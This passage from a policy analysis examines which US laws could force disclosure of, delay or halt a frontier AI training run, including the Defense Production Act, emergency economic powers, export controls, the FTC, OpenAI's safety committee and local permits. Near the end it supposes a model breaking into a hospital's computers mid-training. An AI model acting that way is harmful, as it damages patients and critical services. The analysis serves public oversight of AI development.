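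### A law that expires on day 36

Most of the Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. The stopgap spending law of September 2026 extended those provisions only to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Without another extension, the powers to demand information and issue priority orders will expire on day 36 of the run.

Congress has let the Act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During the second lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts but that work under existing ones could continue. An order issued before 11 December might therefore survive another lapse, but it is less clear that a demand for continuing reports would.

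If the rest of the Defense Production Act lapsed, officials could still approve voluntary agreements, and so protect a joint pause, but they could no longer use the Act to find out about a training run. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the power to approve these agreements among the few sections that do not expire.

### Emergency economic powers

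The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 appears better suited to stopping an activity. It lets a president who has declared an emergency investigate, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transaction. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to 20 years. Presidents use it often, mostly for sanctions. By 2024 it had been the main or only statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, according to LawAI's survey.

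But the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the transaction must involve a foreign country or national. An American company training a model on its own chips in Indiana is not dealing with anyone foreign. Officials could cite the risk of foreign spies stealing the weights to help them declare an emergency, but they would still need a foreign transaction to prohibit.

Judges would probably not let a president use the Act against a company just because it has foreign shareholders. The Act reaches property in which a foreign national has "any interest", and courts have read those words broadly in sanctions cases. But almost every large public company has some foreign shareholders, so counting them would let a president use the Act to control most of the American economy.

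The Supreme Court became more cautious about such readings in February 2026. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The ruling would help a developer that dealt with nobody abroad, but it would not protect one that sold its model to a sanctioned buyer, because it left in place the power to prohibit foreign transactions.

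The Court had earlier ended a moratorium that relied on a broad old statute. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted many evictions to slow the spread of COVID-19, under a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest control. In August 2021 the Court allowed evictions to resume, finding that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its authority. By then the moratorium had protected tenants for nearly a year, with a brief gap, which is much longer than a training run lasts.

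The emergency powers law also exempts information and personal communications. In 2020, two federal courts relied on those exemptions when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Nobody has settled whether model weights count as information under this law.

A much older emergency law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, does not require a foreign threat. In a national emergency, the president can shut down certain devices that emit radio waves and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress was worried that enemy aircraft might steer by American radio signals. In its survey, LawAI considers the argument that computers in a data centre count as such devices, but says that nobody has ever used the power and that it is unlikely to be used on AI. Ball and Frazier dismiss both emergency laws as grounds for requiring AI companies to submit models for review.

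### Model weights and foreign staff

Officials can use export controls to affect a company's work inside the United States. If a foreign person in the country receives controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence. The rule covers engineers on temporary visas, but not citizens or permanent residents.

No rule currently controls model weights as such. The Biden administration's January 2025 framework, since repealed, would have covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could quickly write a new rule. It can also notify a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence because of a risk such as use in biological weapons. In August 2022 it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia with immediate effect. The June 2026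 directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models shows that the department will also act quickly against a developer.

On day 30, the department could therefore tell the company that it needed a licence to share the model with foreign staff, and then not issue any. The company would have to take those staff off the project or keep them away from the weights. This could be seriously disruptive, since many AI researchers come from abroad.

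Losing engineers would probably not stop a training run already under way. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, mostly from hardware failures. It said only three needed significant manual work and software handled the rest. A company that lost a third of its engineers on day 30 might still finish the run close to schedule, then struggle with post-training, where researchers make many more decisions.

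The company could also challenge the 2025 framework's classification of weights as technology. The rule on foreign staff covers technology and source code but not object code, which is software in a form ready to run. The company could argue that weights are closer to object code because they are numbers that computers use and people cannot read. But that argument would weaken its First Amendment case. The Institute for Law & AI thinks weights may be easier to regulate than source code because they communicate nothing to a human reader.

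The controls generally do not apply to software that anyone can obtain freely, so a company could escape them by publishing its model's weights, which would be dangerous.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On 30 September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating the two companies over AI safety. The FTC sent them civil subpoenas on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

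These demands show that the FTC can make developers disclose information even without a statute specific to AI safety. It can also study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Either method would take up much of the 60 days, because companies usually negotiate over what they must produce and can formally object.

The FTC can also seek to stop a training run by asking a federal judge for an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or about to break it. Showing a violation would be difficult. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. No consumer has used a model that is still in training, so officials who knew only that nobody could show the model was safe would have trouble proving that injury was likely.

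A deception case might be easier. If the company had told customers that it would pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but had secretly kept training, the FTC could argue that it had misled them about something that influenced their purchases. The FTC could not make this argument against a company that had promised nothing or had openly withdrawn its promise.

In several settlements over illegally collected data, the FTC made companies delete the models they had trained on that data. If it could establish that a whole training run was unlawful, it could seek the same remedy against the finished model. So far it has used deletion against much smaller systems and in cases about data rather than dangerous abilities. In its survey, LawAI expected the FTC to be more useful for tracking AI development than for licensing it, and cited commentators who considered the agency an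 "awkward tool" for threats to national security.

### OpenAI's commitments to Delaware and California

If the company in the scenario were OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, would also have some influence. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it restructured in October 2025, it needed both officials not to object, and they obtained commitments in return.

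A safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can require the business to reduce risks, even by halting the release of a model that the business's own rules would allow. On safety questions, the business's directors must consider its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board but can observe its meetings.

An attorney general could go to court to enforce the commitments if OpenAI stripped the committee of its powers. But the attorneys general cannot decide for the committee whether to halt a release. The wording also refers to the release of models, not their training. Because the committee oversees the development as well as the deployment of models, it could argue that stopping a training run counts as a way of reducing risk. OpenAI could reply that the most severe step in the text is a halt to release. On that reading,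 the committee would have to wait until after day 90.

Anthropic, Google and Meta made no such commitments, because they were never charities.

### Permits, electricity and ballot measures

Local governments can stop a data centre before it is built. Builders need planning permission, connections to water and electricity, and often an air permit for generators. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

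Those votes could slow AI development a few years from now without affecting the run in the scenario. The company has already installed its chips in a finished building with a working power supply, and a ban on new construction does not normally apply to buildings that were lawful when they opened. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so a project that voters blocked in November 2026 would probably not have trained anything before 2028. The developer of a blocked project may also find another county that wants the tax revenue.

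A data centre could lose power if its generators lack a required permit. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for about a year before the county issued an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Environmental groups argued that xAI had needed the permit from the start. If a court had agreed, it could have ordered the turbines shut down, and the site might have lost much of its power. But no official closed the site, and in the same month xAI released Grok 4, the product of the largest known training run.

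Electricity rules can interrupt computation more directly. A 2025 Texas law requires very large new users to be able to cut their consumption during grid emergencies. A developer covered by the law might have to pause training for a few hours until the emergency passed. Using such a rule to stop training for months because of doubts about a model would be contrary to its purpose, and a court would probably rule that way.

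### Disclosure, delay or a stop

| Power | Most it could plausibly achieve by day 90 | Main point of legal dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | Disclosure of the run's size, security and test results | Whether it allows continuing reports, or access to the model |
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | Delay, or a stop if government work filled the chips | Whether the government can use an order to prevent other work |
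| Emergency economic powers | Loss of foreign customers or investment | Whether a domestic run has a sufficient foreign connection |
| Export control of weights | Delay through the loss of foreign staff | Whether weights are technology, object code or speech |
| Federal Trade Commission | Disclosure, or a stop if a judge found likely deception | Whether an unreleased model can injure consumers |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Preparation to block release | Whether it can halt training as well |
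| Local permits | Usually nothing, unless the site is breaking a rule | Whether officials are using the rule for its proper purpose |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is among those who see potential in using existing powers, including the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers, to address AI. Ball and Frazier are more doubtful and prefer a voluntary arrangement in which companies let the Commerce Department's CAISI examine powerful new models two or three weeks before release. The examination would come after the training run had finished.

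On day 30, officials would probably do best to demand information under the Defense Production Act before the Act lapsed and ask the company to pause while they studied the answers. If the company refused, they could issue a priority order and defend it in court. A president might accept the risk of losing, since even a short interruption would give officials time to examine the model. But if a judge soon struck down the order, courts could become more suspicious of the next one, even if it was based on strong evidence of danger.

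Evidence that a model had caused harm would make most of these powers much stronger. Suppose officials learned on day 40 of a training run that the model had broken into a hospital's computers. Prosecutors could investigate a crime, the FTC could point to a real injury, and a judge would take a claim of national defence more seriously. If officials knew only that nobody could show the model was safe, they would have to persuade a court that this uncertainty justified stopping the run.

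### Existing powers under the six tests

| Test | Federal demands for information | Federal orders used to stop a run | State and local powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The president, the Commerce Department and the FTC | The president or an agency, subject to quick court review | Attorneys general, councils, voters and utilities |
| What it withholds | Nothing; it imposes a duty to answer | Use of the chips, access by foreign staff, or foreign business | Permission to build or connect; in OpenAI's case, release |
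| Whom it reaches | Almost any developer in the United States | Developers whose conduct fits the statute | Sites within the area, and OpenAI |
| What happens if nobody acts | Training continues in private | Training continues | Existing sites keep running; new ones wait for permits |
| How breaches come to light | Subpoenas, inspections and whistleblowers | Inspections, staff records and reports from suppliers | Visible construction, neighbours and meter readings |
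| What a breach costs | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison under the Defense Production Act | The same for priority orders; up to 20 years in prison under the emergency and export laws | Fines, closure of an unlawful site, or a lawsuit by an attorney general |
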